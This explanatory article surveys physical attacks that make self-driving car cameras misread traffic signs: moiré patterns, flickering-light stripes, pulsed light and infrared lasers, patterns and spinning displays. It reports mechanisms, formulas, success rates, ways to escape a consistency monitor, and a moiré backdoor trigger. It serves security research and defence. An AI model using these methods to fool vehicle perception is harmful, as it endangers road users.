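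Niu and colleagues described their attack as stealthy because people expect moiré in photographs of screens and don't find it suspicious. They judged this by comparing pictures themselves, without volunteers. Increasing ε from 4 to 32 made little visible difference, because the moiré hid the added errors. This kind of stealth matters for someone looking at the camera's picture, but not for a driver looking at the street, where there is no moiré.

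### A hidden traffic sign

Qi Xia and Qian Chen of the University of Texas at San Antonio used that difference in the Moiré Injection Attack, which they presented at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in December 2024. According to the paper's title, the attack exploits the camera's colour filter array "to inject hidden traffic sign". That makes it an appearing attack, so the false pattern has to resemble something specific, unlike in the Moiré Attack.

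The paper's listing and later citations establish this outline but not how well the attack works. They do not give any success rate, the cameras, recognisers, distances, angles or lighting used in the experiments, the limits that Xia and Chen acknowledged, or whether anyone tested if people notice the pattern. These details are unavailable, and results from the Moiré Attack cannot replace them because that attack involved neither traffic signs nor a hidden figure.

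Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues cite the moiré attack as one of four earlier attacks with assumptions about the attacker's knowledge similar to those for their infrared display. They assume that the attacker has no access to the recogniser's internals but has general knowledge of the system from public sources or a camera of the same type. For a moiré attack, this knowledge would presumably include the type of colour filter array, because the false colours depend on it.

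It is less clear whether Xia and Chen used a print, a screen or something else to carry the pattern. In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) put the attack in a group called "camera sign misdetection", which they describe as working through an "image patch". That suggests something printed, but the same group includes an attack with flickering lamps and one with a projector, so the pattern may not have been printed.

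### Would the false sign last long enough?

The striped surface from the previous section gives an idea of how long a hidden figure could last. The surface is 75 centimetres wide, its stripes repeat every 21 millimetres, and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Suppose the stripes inside the figure's outline are shifted by half a period relative to those outside.

At 21 metres the background has one uniform tint, for example orange, and the figure has the opposite one, blue. This is where the figure is clearest. At other distances, orange and blue bands run across both the figure and the background and break them up. The number of bands across the surface at d metres is

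35.7 × |d − 21| / d

If the figure is readable as long as this number is below one half, the camera has to be between about 20.7 and 21.3 metres away. The car crosses this stretch of 0.6 metres quickly:

| Speed | Frames in the stretch, at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|
| 5 km/h | 13 |
| 30 km/h | 2.1 |
| 50 km/h | 1.3 |
| 100 km/h | 0.6 |

The figure isn't stable within the stretch either. At 21 metres, a sideways shift of one pixel in the image swaps orange and blue, and a shift of half a pixel turns both grey, so the figure disappears. As the car approaches, a surface three metres to the side of the camera's path moves outwards in the image by about eight pixels over the 0.6-metre stretch, so the figure would swap colours about eight times. Even at 5 kilometres an hour, it would swap once every 1.6 frames, and a recogniser that relies on colour would rarely get the same picture twice in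 a row.

A recogniser that relies on shape could tolerate the colour swaps, but it would have little contrast to work with. In the earlier example, the orange and blue areas differed in brightness by only 37 levels out of 255, even with perfectly sharp stripes. Tilt is also a problem, because if the camera rolls by 0.8 degrees relative to the stripes, half a band runs across the surface, even at exactly 21 metres. Many roads slope sideways by about 2% to drain rainwater, which alone tilts a car by 1.1 degrees.

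Two things help the attacker. The first is that the attacker would not need to know the camera's focal length exactly for the figure to appear briefly. A longer or shorter focal length changes the distance at which the camera has its clearest view, but the camera still passes through that distance as the car approaches. The second is the memory for signs that Wang and colleagues observed in cars on sale. If such a system accepts a sign after a single frame, a brief appearance may be enough, but if it requires three matching frames in a row, the car would have to travel at less than about 21 kilometres an hour for three frames to fit into the stretch, even without the colour swaps.

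A stationary car is the easiest target. If it happens to stop at the right distance, the view stays the same, and the figure could last for many frames. But a false sign matters less when the car isn't moving, unless the system still has the sign stored when the car drives off.

These calculations concern one simple pattern, and Xia and Chen may have designed one whose effect lasts longer. But they show that a convincing test would have to report the number of consecutive frames with the same false reading while the car is moving. A success rate from still photographs at a well-chosen distance would be a poor measure of the danger on a road.

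### How later work has treated the attack

Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe each group of attacks as a chain of errors from a sensor to the car's behaviour, with conditions for each error to lead to the next. In the group that includes the Moiré Injection Attack, the camera misreads a sign, and the car then plans wrongly and breaks a traffic rule. This chain depends on the situation and on the car having no map data. A car with a map of speed limits, for example, could detect that a new limit does not match the map.

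They also rate how continuous the errors are. "Low" means that an attack affects a single frame, "medium" several frames but not consistently, and "high" every frame reliably. They rate sign misdetection "high", but they base this on one representative chain for the whole group of five papers, so it isn't a measurement of the Moiré Injection Attack. Under their rules, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames rates at most "medium" before object tracking, which may then raise the rating. The simple striped figure above would rate "low" at 50 kilometres an hour.

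Zhang, Luo and colleagues raise the same difficulty in their discussion of camera attacks. The attacker fixes the pattern in advance, but movement and distance keep changing the camera's view. They note that attackers can partly overcome this by designing a pattern to work across many simulated views. This approach is promising for stickers, which look much the same from 15 metres as from 20. It should be harder for moiré, because the false bands can change completely within a metre.

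Unlike a printed pattern, an attack with controlled light can respond to the car's movement. *Demo* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a flickering-light attack that adjusts its timing as the car moves, so that the false reading stays stable.

The extreme sensitivity of moiré can be an advantage for other purposes, and *Moiré Video Authentication* proposes using it as a sign that a video is genuine. The method places two layers of fine lines a small distance apart in front of the camera, and the position of the resulting bands depends closely on where the camera is. Both layers are outside the camera, so the bands do not come from the colour filter array, but they are similarly difficult to keep steady from a moving viewpoint.

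*Moiré Backdoor Attack (MBA)* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used moiré against pedestrian detectors, in a kind of attack that needs less control over the pattern's shape. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model so that it works normally until a particular trigger appears in the image. Wei and colleagues chose moiré as the trigger because people do not see it in the scene and it arises only when a sensor records the image. They describe the patterns as irregular, which would be a serious problem for a hidden speed-limit sign, but a trigger can have any shape that the model has learned to respond to. However, the attacker needs access to the model before it goes into the car, which is a far stronger requirement than placing a pattern beside a road.

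In the first version of their survey, from September 2024, Kühr and colleagues pointed out a gap in research on the colour filter array. The Moiré Injection Attack filled that gap three months later. Kühr and colleagues had included the Moiré Attack in their survey, but they described it as exploiting the regular arrangement of the sensor's light-sensitive elements and classed it with fixed physical patterns such as stickers. In 2026, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues compared their infrared display with five earlier physical attacks. They left the Moiré Injection Attack out of this comparison, although they cited it elsewhere in the paper. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of the Moiré Injection Attack.

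## How does flickering light change the sign a camera records?

A lamp that flickers more than about 50 to 90 times a second looks steady to people, but it can put stripes across a sign in a camera's image. The stripes appear because a rolling shutter exposes each row of the image at a different moment of the flicker.

Researchers have used such stripes to make a recogniser misread a stop sign as the same wrong sign for most of a car's approach. They did this only at low speed and with a recogniser they had assembled themselves.

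### From flicker to stripes

During a row's exposure, each pixel adds up the daylight and the lamp light that the sign reflects. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, model the result as

pixel value = A + L × g

Here A is the value from the ambient light alone, L is what the lamp would add if it shone at full strength throughout the exposure, and g is the lamp's average strength during that row's exposure, from 0 to 1. All pixels in a row have the same g, so the lamp can only produce horizontal stripes.

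The distance from one bright stripe to the next depends on how many rows start their exposure during one flicker cycle:

stripe spacing in rows = flicker period / row time

For example, suppose a sensor's rows start 20 microseconds apart, and a lamp is repeatedly on for 500 microseconds and then off for 500 microseconds. The flicker period is 1,000 microseconds, so the pattern repeats every 1,000 / 20 = 50 rows, about half of them bright and half dark. A sign 75 rows tall in the image spans one and a half cycles.

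The stripes are strong only if the exposure is short. If the exposure lasts exactly one flicker cycle, every row collects the light of one whole flash and the stripes vanish. The table gives the share of the exposure for which the example lamp is on.

| Exposure time | Brightest row | Darkest row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 ms | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 ms | 67% | 33% |
| 1 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 ms | 56% | 44% |

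*They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) gives a related limit for a single flash. The number of rows the flash brightens is roughly the sum of its duration and the exposure time, divided by the row time. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, even the briefest flash brightens about 50 rows of the sensor in the example.

A lamp with separate red, green and blue elements can produce coloured stripes by flickering each colour differently. The stripes' appearance also depends on the sign's paint. Red paint reflects little blue light, so a blue stripe changes the white letters of a stop sign much more than the red around them, and black print hardly changes. The attacker can therefore tint bands of a sign but can't draw a new symbol on it.

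### Why the stripes drift

The stripes stay in place only if the lamp completes a whole number of flicker cycles between the start of one frame and the start of the next. At 30 frames a second, frames start 33.3 milliseconds apart, which is 33⅓ cycles of the lamp in the example. Each frame therefore starts a third of a cycle later in the flicker than the one before, and the stripes move up by about 17 rows. If the lamp's rate differs by one cycle per second from a rate that would keep the stripes still, they drift by one full spacing every second.

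Even when the stripes stay fixed in the frame, the pattern on the sign can change, because the sign grows and moves in the picture. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres tall covers 50 rows at 30 metres and 150 rows at 10 metres. If each stripe cycle is 50 rows tall, the sign shows one cycle at 30 metres and three at 10 metres, and the recogniser may classify the sign differently each time the pattern changes.

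A car can reject a changing result more easily than a steady false one. If the recogniser reports a stop sign, then "no entry", then "priority road" within a second, software that waits for several matching frames accepts none of them. A monitoring program could also detect the changes and hand control to the driver or stop the car safely. If the recogniser instead reports "priority road" in frame after frame, its output looks the same as it would for a real priority sign. A changing result can still cause harm if the car stores a sign after a single detection.

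### The first demonstrations used single images

Sayles and colleagues lit everyday objects with a flickering LED lamp and photographed them with a phone. They used a simulation of the camera to search for a flicker pattern that would make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. Because they could not control when the phone took the picture, they preferred patterns that worked wherever the stripes produced by the flicker landed in the image.

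In one test, the attack made the classifier label a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken from different positions at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. Without the attack, it labelled all the photographs correctly. At 1/750 of a second, the "perfume" rate fell to 72%, and in a separate test the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250. The attacker could not pick just any label, so Sayles and colleagues first looked for wrong labels that stripes could easily produce, then aimed for one of them. In simulation, the attack made the classifier label a street sign "monitor" or "park bench" 99% of the time. The researchers expected such attacks in dim or controlled indoor lighting, for example against a smart doorbell. They scored each photograph separately.

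Köhler and colleagues aimed a flickering laser at the camera lens and produced stripes in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried. A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, showed none. They then recorded the stripe patterns and laid them over existing driving and surveillance videos, producing about seven million altered frames. Object detectors missed up to 75% of the objects they had found in the original frames.

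That figure counts any missed object, such as a car or a pedestrian, and Köhler and colleagues never shone the laser at a camera in a moving car. The attacker in this work also cannot know where in the frame the stripes will land, so it cannot single out a sign. But the attack was harder to detect than blinding a camera. When Köhler and colleagues compared successive frames for sudden changes, with a threshold that caused no false alarms, they detected every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the rolling-shutter attacks, even in the setting least favourable to the attacker.

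### How GhostStripe holds the stripes still

In 2024, a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and two other universities addressed the problem of drift with GhostStripe, a system described in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*. GhostStripe shines an LED lamp on the sign instead of at the car. A roadside device measures the car's distance, and the system uses that distance to calculate the sign's size and position in the camera's image. It then stretches or shifts the flicker pattern to match.

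There are two versions, which make different assumptions about access to the car:

- GhostStripe1 needs no access to the car. It matches the flicker to the camera's frame rate, so the stripes stop drifting, but it can't detect when a frame starts. The stripes settle at a random height on the sign, and the attacker cannot choose which wrong sign the recogniser reports.
- GhostStripe2 also uses a sensor on the power cable of the car's camera, which detects the start of each frame and signals it to the lamp by radio. The attacker can then control where the stripes fall and aim for a chosen wrong sign. Someone has to install the sensor on that particular car, and the paper suggests a repair workshop that colludes with the attacker.

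Both versions require the camera's specifications and a copy of the recogniser. In the paper's "black-box" tests, the attacker could not see inside the recogniser but could run it and read its labels and confidence scores. That is much more access than an attacker would normally have to the recogniser in a car on sale. The system also adapts to one approaching car at a time, so it can't mislead cars in two lanes at once unless their views happen to match.

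### The road tests

The team put a camera behind the windscreen of a car. It was the main camera in the hardware design that the Chinese company Baidu recommends for Apollo, its self-driving platform. They drove towards a full-size stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour on a partly cloudy day and recorded video from 32 metres to 10 metres away. The camera's exposure time was 1/1000 of a second.

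Their recogniser used a YOLO detector to find the sign and a small neural network to classify it. They had trained the classifier on 43 types of German road sign, and without the attack it classified every sign in their own videos correctly. The lamp had almost no effect on the detector, so the attack changed how the sign was classified but did not hide it.

The table gives the average share of frames that the classifier misread. The last column counts frames read as the attacker's chosen wrong sign for GhostStripe2, and as the most common wrong sign in each drive for attacks that did not target a particular sign.

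| Attack | Any wrong sign | One particular wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Method of Sayles and colleagues, without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 73.4% to 81.5% | about 50% |
| GhostStripe2, without adapting to the car's movement | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2 | at least 89.5% in every drive | 82.4% to 83.2% |

The ends of each range are the results for the black-box and white-box versions of the attack. For GhostStripe2 the two hardly differ, so knowing the recogniser's internals helped little once the attacker had a copy to experiment on.

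The untimed method misled the classifier in more than half of the frames, but the classifier's predictions kept changing. The team measured this with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all predictions within a time window are the same and rises as they become more varied. The untimed attack's entropy averaged 2.55 over 1.5-second windows. Assuming the unit is bits, as is usual, that is as varied as about six equally common predictions.

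The widely quoted figure of 94% comes from the best drive with GhostStripe1, in which the classifier misread over 94% of frames as the same wrong sign. In the best drive with GhostStripe2, it misread over 97% of frames as the chosen sign, "priority road". Typical results were lower, especially for GhostStripe1, which produced one consistent wrong sign in only about half of the frames. When any wrong sign counted, the white-box version of GhostStripe1 succeeded in at least 96.8% of frames in half of the drives, but a few poor drives lowered the average to 81.5%.

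GhostStripe2 worked better at close range. It made the classifier report the attacker's chosen sign in only 46.7% of frames when the real sign first came into view, but in over 80% within 25 metres. This increase helps the attacker if the car gives more weight to recent readings, but a driver assistance system that stores the first confident reading might keep the correct one.

The team found no clear effect of speed at 10, 20 and 30 kilometres an hour. They did not test higher speeds, which give the attack less time to work. At 10 kilometres an hour, a car takes about 7.9 seconds to cover the 22 metres of the test, and the camera records almost 240 frames. At 50 kilometres an hour, it would take 1.6 seconds, or about 48 frames. The lamp also has less time at higher speeds to respond to each measurement of the car's position, and very fast cars may require a quicker system, according to the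 paper.

The wrong signs an attacker can produce depend on the real sign. In tests with a stationary camera 16 metres away, the white-box version of GhostStripe2 turned a stop sign into a 30 km/h limit in 99.1% of frames and a 30 km/h limit into an 80 km/h limit in all frames. A yield sign was much harder to alter, probably because no other sign has its upside-down triangle. The white-box attack still turned it into "priority road" in 97.3% of frames, but the black-box attack, which works without knowledge of the classifier's internals, succeeded in only 10.1%. The black-box version of GhostStripe1 never made the classifier misread the yield sign.

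These tests measured how the recogniser labelled recorded video. The car did not steer, brake or accelerate in response, and the team knew of no public driving software that acted on signs read during a drive.

### Daylight and exposure time

The team used a one-tenth-scale indoor model of the road to study how light affects the attack. With exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, GhostStripe2 worked well across the whole range of distances. At 1/500 it worked well only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never produced the chosen wrong sign.

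For the camera in these tests, a sign 75 centimetres tall at 20 metres covers about 150 rows, which start their exposures one after another over about 4.5 milliseconds. The lamp can give four or five parts of the sign clearly different colours when each row is exposed for 1 millisecond, but at 4 milliseconds the colours blend across nearly the whole sign.

Bright daylight makes the camera use a shorter exposure, which keeps the stripes sharp, but it also overpowers the lamp's light. In the indoor tests, the attack weakened as the surrounding light increased, and the team expected direct sunlight on the sign to be a problem. At night the lamp is easily brighter than its surroundings, but the stripes blur if the camera lengthens its exposure to compensate for the dark.

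The 2024 paper argues that self-driving cars usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, but it cites a general photography guide for this rather than measurements from cars. However, LED traffic lights and signs flicker, and a very short exposure can catch them while they are off. Domeke and colleagues point out that engineers have used longer exposures to record such lamps reliably. A camera set this way would probably resist GhostStripe as a side effect.

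### What the journal version added

*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is an extended journal version of the work, published online in October 2025 and in an issue dated January 2026. Its main road-test figures, including the 94% and 97%, are from 2024, not from a second trial.

A new test removed the assumption that the attacker has a copy of the recogniser. The team gave the sign images from the earlier drives to a classifier that the attack had not used in its search. Both versions of the attack became less effective. GhostStripe2 lost much more than GhostStripe1 because its stripes suit one classifier and one chosen sign. An attacker who doesn't know the recogniser may therefore still cause some wrong answer, but would find it much harder to choose which wrong answer it gives.

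The journal version also compared a matte stop sign with one covered in reflective sheeting, which real road signs usually have. GhostStripe2 worked about equally well on both in dimmer light, but in brighter light it weakened more with distance on the reflective sign. Guo and colleagues suggest that the sheeting reflected less of the lamp's light and more of the daylight towards the camera. Results from matte signs may therefore overstate the danger in bright conditions.

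To test whether a stable attack is harder to notice, the GhostStripe researchers built a monitor that raises an alarm when the sign classifier's answers vary too much within 1.5 seconds. They set its threshold using simulated sequences of ordinary signs. With false alarms in under 0.2% of cases, GhostStripe2 escaped the monitor in 73.3% of trials, while the untimed attack hardly ever did. With a stricter threshold, which caused false alarms in 5.3% of cases, GhostStripe2 escaped in 30.3% of trials. Holding the stripes still therefore makes the attack harder to detect, but the classifier's answers still changed often enough under GhostStripe2 for the stricter monitor to catch most trials.

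The other new tests did not involve another car. Indoors, the attack also worked on yellow and blue signs and with a second camera, although it was weaker when that camera had a shorter focal length, which makes the sign smaller in the image. In simulation, the stripes could also stop a detector from finding a stop sign, but this required shorter exposures and shorter distances than misleading the classifier did. The team also developed software to detect and remove the stripes.

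### Light aimed at the camera instead of the sign

Rolling Colors, an attack that Yan, Xu and colleagues presented in 2022, uses a laser to put a coloured stripe over a traffic light in the image. According to *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), the attack made software mistake red for green and green for red, and it worked better at turning green into red. The attacker had to track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera.

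A laser aimed at the lens adds light directly to the image, so it can colour even the dark parts of a scene and doesn't have to outshine the sunlight on a sign. But the attacker has to keep the beam on a small lens in a moving car. GhostStripe avoids this problem by shining a lamp on the sign, which scatters the light towards the road. However, the lamp has to compete with daylight, and the sign's paint limits the colours the attack can produce.

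### Pulsed light and merged exposures

The pulsed-light attack that Domeke and colleagues published in September 2026 also aims light at the camera, but it targets a later step, in which a high-dynamic-range camera merges several exposures into one picture. The exposures normally agree once the camera adjusts for their different lengths. For example, a surface that gives a pixel value of 10 in a 1-millisecond exposure gives 80 in an 8-millisecond one, and both correspond to 10 per millisecond. If a pulse of light falls only within the longer exposure and adds 120 to its pixel value, that exposure corresponds to 25 per millisecond, and the camera has two conflicting measurements of the same surface.

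The manufacturer's software determines how a camera resolves the conflict, and that software is usually secret. Domeke and colleagues therefore compared finished pictures taken under pulsed light with those taken under steady light of the same measured brightness and those taken under flashes at random intervals. They made every comparison indoors in dim light, with the lamp two metres from the camera.

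The results varied widely between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and on a Wyze home security camera a third were. The Wyze pictures were slightly darker than with no lamp at all, even though the lamp added light to the scene. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in only part of the image. These differences from steady light suggest that the timing of the pulses matters as well as their brightness. Merging exposures is probably not the only cause, because a camera that did not merge them was also affected. Compared with steady light, 27% of its frames lost at least half of their brightness, though only 1% lost 80%.

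Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software openpilot. The car was parked, with the lamp three metres directly in front of the camera. The images showed glare, lens flare and a dark horizontal band across the road. An orange traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. The openpilot display showed neither the green path it had shown on a clear road nor the red path it had shown with an object ahead.

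The area of the image showing a speed-limit sign instead became brighter in every frame, typically about twice as bright, and its measured contrast with the background also rose. Glare and flare made the sign harder to see in the example pictures, but Domeke and colleagues did not test whether any software could still read it. They compared the pulsed light in the car only with the lamp switched off, not with steady light, so the test can't separate a failure of merging from ordinary glare, and the dark band might come from the row-by-row exposure.

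The simulations suggest that the attack is dangerous mainly at night and at close range. The darkening effect weakened sharply beyond about ten metres, and in daylight the image's brightness changed by less than about 8% even at two metres.

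## How does infrared light change the sign a camera records?

If a car's camera has no infrared-blocking filter, it records near-infrared light as visible colour. An attacker can light part of a sign with an infrared lamp or laser, and the camera records a coloured patch that a driver cannot see. Researchers have used such patches to make recognisers misread signs filmed from slowly moving cars. In one study, they made recognisers report a speed limit that the researchers had chosen. They obtained all these results indoors, at night or in weak daylight.

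### Why infrared light appears as a colour

A photodiode produces a signal when light frees electrons in the silicon, and near-infrared light has enough energy to do this. The dyes of the colour filter array do little to stop it. They only have to separate the visible colours, because a blocking filter in front of the sensor normally removes the infrared. *Incorporating Near-Infrared Information into Semantic Image Segmentation* (2014) explains that the colour filter material is transparent to near-infrared light, and shows this with measurements from a Nikon camera without its blocking filter. Li and colleagues note that removing the blocking filter is enough to turn an ordinary colour camera into an infrared one.

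Because photodiodes do not distinguish between wavelengths, a pixel with a red filter counts infrared light as red, and one with a blue filter counts it as blue. If infrared raised all three colours equally, the lit area would simply look brighter. It looks coloured for two reasons:

- The dyes differ. Just beyond the visible range, the red filter already lets most of the light through while the green and blue filters still block much of it, so the patch looks red. At longer wavelengths the three filters behave more alike.
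- White balance multiplies the three colours by different amounts. Suppose infrared adds 40 to every raw value, and the processor multiplies red by 2, green by 1 and blue by 1.6. The finished values rise by 80, 40 and 64, which gives a magenta tint.

The same lamp can therefore look red to one camera and purple or magenta to another.

Night vision is the main reason for leaving the infrared-blocking filter out of a car's camera. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) adds that the filter makes lane markings harder to detect and raises the cost of each camera.

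### From false lights to laser spots

Wang et al. (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, used infrared light to create false traffic lights and objects in the camera's image. The light also disrupted the software that works out the car's position from landmarks, which treated the magenta spots it produced in the image as fixed points in the scene. They tested the attack on a Tesla Model 3 and a commercial self-driving platform. But they did not study traffic signs, and their lamp had to shine directly at the camera, which is difficult when the car is moving.

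Like GhostStripe, *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by lighting the sign instead of the camera, but it used an infrared laser. The camera records a round, grainy spot. The grain, called speckle, arises because laser light waves scattered by a rough surface reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others.

An infrared spot in the wrong place often has no effect. Sato and colleagues photographed spots of different sizes and strengths, simulated others by interpolation, and searched for the combination that most reduced the recogniser's confidence in the correct sign. The search required access to the recogniser's confidence scores but not its internals. In an indoor test on a stop sign, randomly placed spots never misled three of the four recognisers and misled the fourth in 20% of trials, while optimised spots misled all four in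 every trial. A 25 mph speed limit sign was easier to attack, and random spots succeeded in 10% to 100% of trials, depending on the recogniser.

The researchers tested four cameras: two automotive models, a hobbyist camera and a webcam. In indoor trials with the camera three metres from the sign, the attack succeeded every time on three of them. On the fourth, an automotive model, it succeeded in 90% of the trials that used one particular classifier on the stop sign, and in all the others. In the example pictures, the classifier read the stop sign as "yield", "no U-turn", "no entry" or "traffic signals", depending on the camera.

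The attack also depended on the viewing angle. With the camera one metre to the side of the sign, one classifier misread the stop sign in every trial at distances of three to six metres, but it never did so with the camera 1.5 metres to the side. Sato and colleagues suggest this is because the speckle looks different from another angle.

In the outdoor tests, the researchers drove a car towards the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 kilometres an hour. The classifiers misidentified the sign in at least 80.5% of frames, by day and by night. A car covers 12 metres in 3.3 seconds at 13 kilometres an hour, but in 0.9 seconds at 50. The researchers did not test such speeds because their site was too small and they considered doing so unsafe.

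### Choosing the false sign

A single spot gives the attacker little control over which wrong sign the recogniser outputs. Zimmer and colleagues replaced it with a pattern of small squares, projected onto the sign with an infrared lamp instead of a laser. Each square is either lit or left in shadow. The lit squares all add the same colour to the recorded image, and that colour depends on the camera.

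To predict the result, Zimmer and colleagues photographed signs with and without the lamp and fitted a simple formula for each colour c:

new value of c = old value of c + ρ_c × old red value

The factor ρ_c measures how strongly the lamp affects that colour. It is largest for red and falls as the surrounding light gets brighter. The formula uses the original red value for all three colours, on the assumption that paint that reflects red light well also reflects infrared well. The table applies the formula to a speed limit sign, with made-up ρ_c values of 0.5 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue.

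| Part of the sign | Red, green, blue in shadow | Red, green, blue with infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Red ring | 150, 30, 30 | 225, 60, 75 |
| White background | 180, 180, 180 | 255, 216, 234 |
| Black number | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 24, 26 |

Infrared light makes the sign's white background look pink and its ring look brighter in the camera's image, but hardly changes the number. The attacker can't use it to produce green or blue, darken the paint or erase the number. They can still add edges and marks by leaving squares in shadow, because these look darker than the lit paint around them.

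The colour shift also depends on the equipment. In an indoor test by Sato and colleagues, the laser raised blue values most, whereas the lamp in the later study raised red values most. An attack designed for one camera could therefore produce different colours on another. Zimmer and colleagues tried ten of their patterns on a second, automotive camera, and nine still worked.

An attack that aims for a particular false sign is called targeted. Suppose a classifier looks at an altered stop sign and gives "yield" a score of 45%, "stop" 35% and "50 km/h limit" 20%. An attacker who wants any wrong answer has succeeded, but one who wants the speed limit has failed. For a targeted attack, the search tries to minimise

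highest score of any other sign − score of the wanted sign

and succeeds when the result is negative. It starts with a random pattern, changes some of the squares and keeps the change only if this difference shrinks. It repeats this hundreds of times if necessary. To make the final pattern more robust, the researchers tested each candidate under simulated changes in distance, angle, brightness and blur.

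Similar signs are easier to confuse. In simulations with German signs in near darkness, the attack turned lower speed limits into 120 km/h in 99.9% of cases, after an average of 28 queries to the classifier. Turning a stop sign into a chosen speed limit worked in only 76.4% of cases and took 376 queries.

In the physical tests, the researchers made ten patterns for each of five goals. Indoors, all 50 worked. In a car park, with the camera four metres from the sign, nine of the ten patterns for lowering a speed limit worked, as did eight of the ten for raising one and all the patterns for the other three goals. A plain patch of infrared light did not mislead the classifier, so the pattern itself caused the errors.

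They then drove past the signs, starting 30 metres away. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack achieved its goal.

| Goal | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a chosen lower limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a chosen higher limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 79.8% | 85.7% |

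The attack succeeded more often when it aimed for a chosen sign than when it aimed for any wrong sign, even though every targeted success also gives a wrong answer. The rows come from different patterns, and probably different signs, so they do not show that targeting is easier. Targeting was usually harder in the simulations, which tested each goal on many signs.

In the drive with the best result, the classifier output the attacker's chosen sign in 162 of 163 frames. A car that waits for several matching readings would probably have accepted that sign.

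### A spinning display in front of the sign

The projected pattern is fixed once the attacker has made it. With the infrared display mentioned earlier, an attack Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues published in June 2026, the attacker can change the picture or switch it off by remote control. The display consists of spinning blades with infrared LEDs, mounted in front of the sign. A camera with a long enough exposure adds up the light from a full turn and records a bright disc or two bright wedges. A person sees only the nearly transparent spinning blades and can still read the sign.

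The researchers filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5 to 20 metres away, using a camera without an infrared filter. The table shows how often two classifiers misread the signs indoors with the largest display, 30 centimetres across. Each range covers the results for the disc and the wedges.

| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 99.7–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
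| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 41–91% | 78–100% | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| 30 km/h, ResNet-50 | 3–17% | 77–79% | 96–100% | 56–88% |
| 30 km/h, ConvNeXt small | 2–4% | 84–99.5% | 41–100% | 84–100% |

ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in nearly every frame, but both classifiers usually read the 30 km/h sign correctly at 5 metres. In night tests under car headlights, however, they misread it at that distance in 27% to 100% of frames. A 20-centimetre display also worked better at 5 metres than the 30-centimetre one, causing misreadings in 20% to 100% of frames indoors.

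The results varied even more across all 12 models in the study. Seven were trained on German traffic signs and five on general image collections. Of the ten models not in the table, most never misread the stop sign at 5 metres, and most misread it in every frame at 20 metres. A larger version of ConvNeXt was an exception, misreading it in at most 22% of frames at any distance. The detector Faster R-CNN missed or misread the stop sign only at 20 metres, and only when the display showed the wedges.

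If a classifier misreads a sign until the car is 5 metres away, the correct reading may still come too late. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers those 5 metres in 0.36 seconds. A late reading matters more for a stop sign than for a speed limit, which the car can still obey after passing the sign.

The researchers also put a 15-centimetre display on the 30 km/h sign and drove towards it five times in an indoor car park, at up to 10 km/h. Five of the seven models they tested misread the sign in 59% to 98% of frames. ResNet-50 did so in 28% to 64%, and the larger ConvNeXt in 23% to 60%.

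The models read almost all the images correctly when the LEDs were off and the blades were still spinning, so the blades were not the cause. Adding an infrared filter to the same camera made the display disappear from the picture.

An extra test suggests that the colour of the disc matters. The researchers built a version with visible LEDs and placed it in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused a misreading in every frame at all four distances. A red disc caused none at 5 metres and almost none at 15. The camera in this study recorded infrared light as magenta, which may have helped the attack. The same display might work less well against a stop sign if the camera recorded infrared as red.

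### Why bright daylight defeats these attacks

The spinning display needs a long exposure. To record the whole picture, the camera's shutter must stay open for at least one full turn:

exposure time ≥ 1 / turns per second

Cameras use short exposures in bright daylight. The GhostStripe road tests used an exposure of 1/1000 of a second. To show the whole picture in that time, the display would have to turn 1,000 times a second, and the tips of a 30-centimetre display would move at about 940 metres a second, nearly three times the speed of sound. At any practical speed, the blades complete only a small part of a turn during the exposure, so the camera records only a small part of the picture. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues therefore say the attack is limited to dawn and night-time for typical cameras.

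Flickering-light attacks, by contrast, need short exposures to keep their stripes sharp, so an exposure that weakens one kind of attack may help the other.

The laser spot and the projected pattern don't depend on exposure time in this way, but they have less effect in brighter daylight. If the light on a sign becomes ten times brighter, the camera cuts its exposure to about a tenth to keep the picture from washing out, so the infrared adds only a tenth as much to the pixel values. For example, a lamp that adds 60 levels to the red value at 1,000 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) would add about 6 at 10,000 lux and less than 1 at 100,000.

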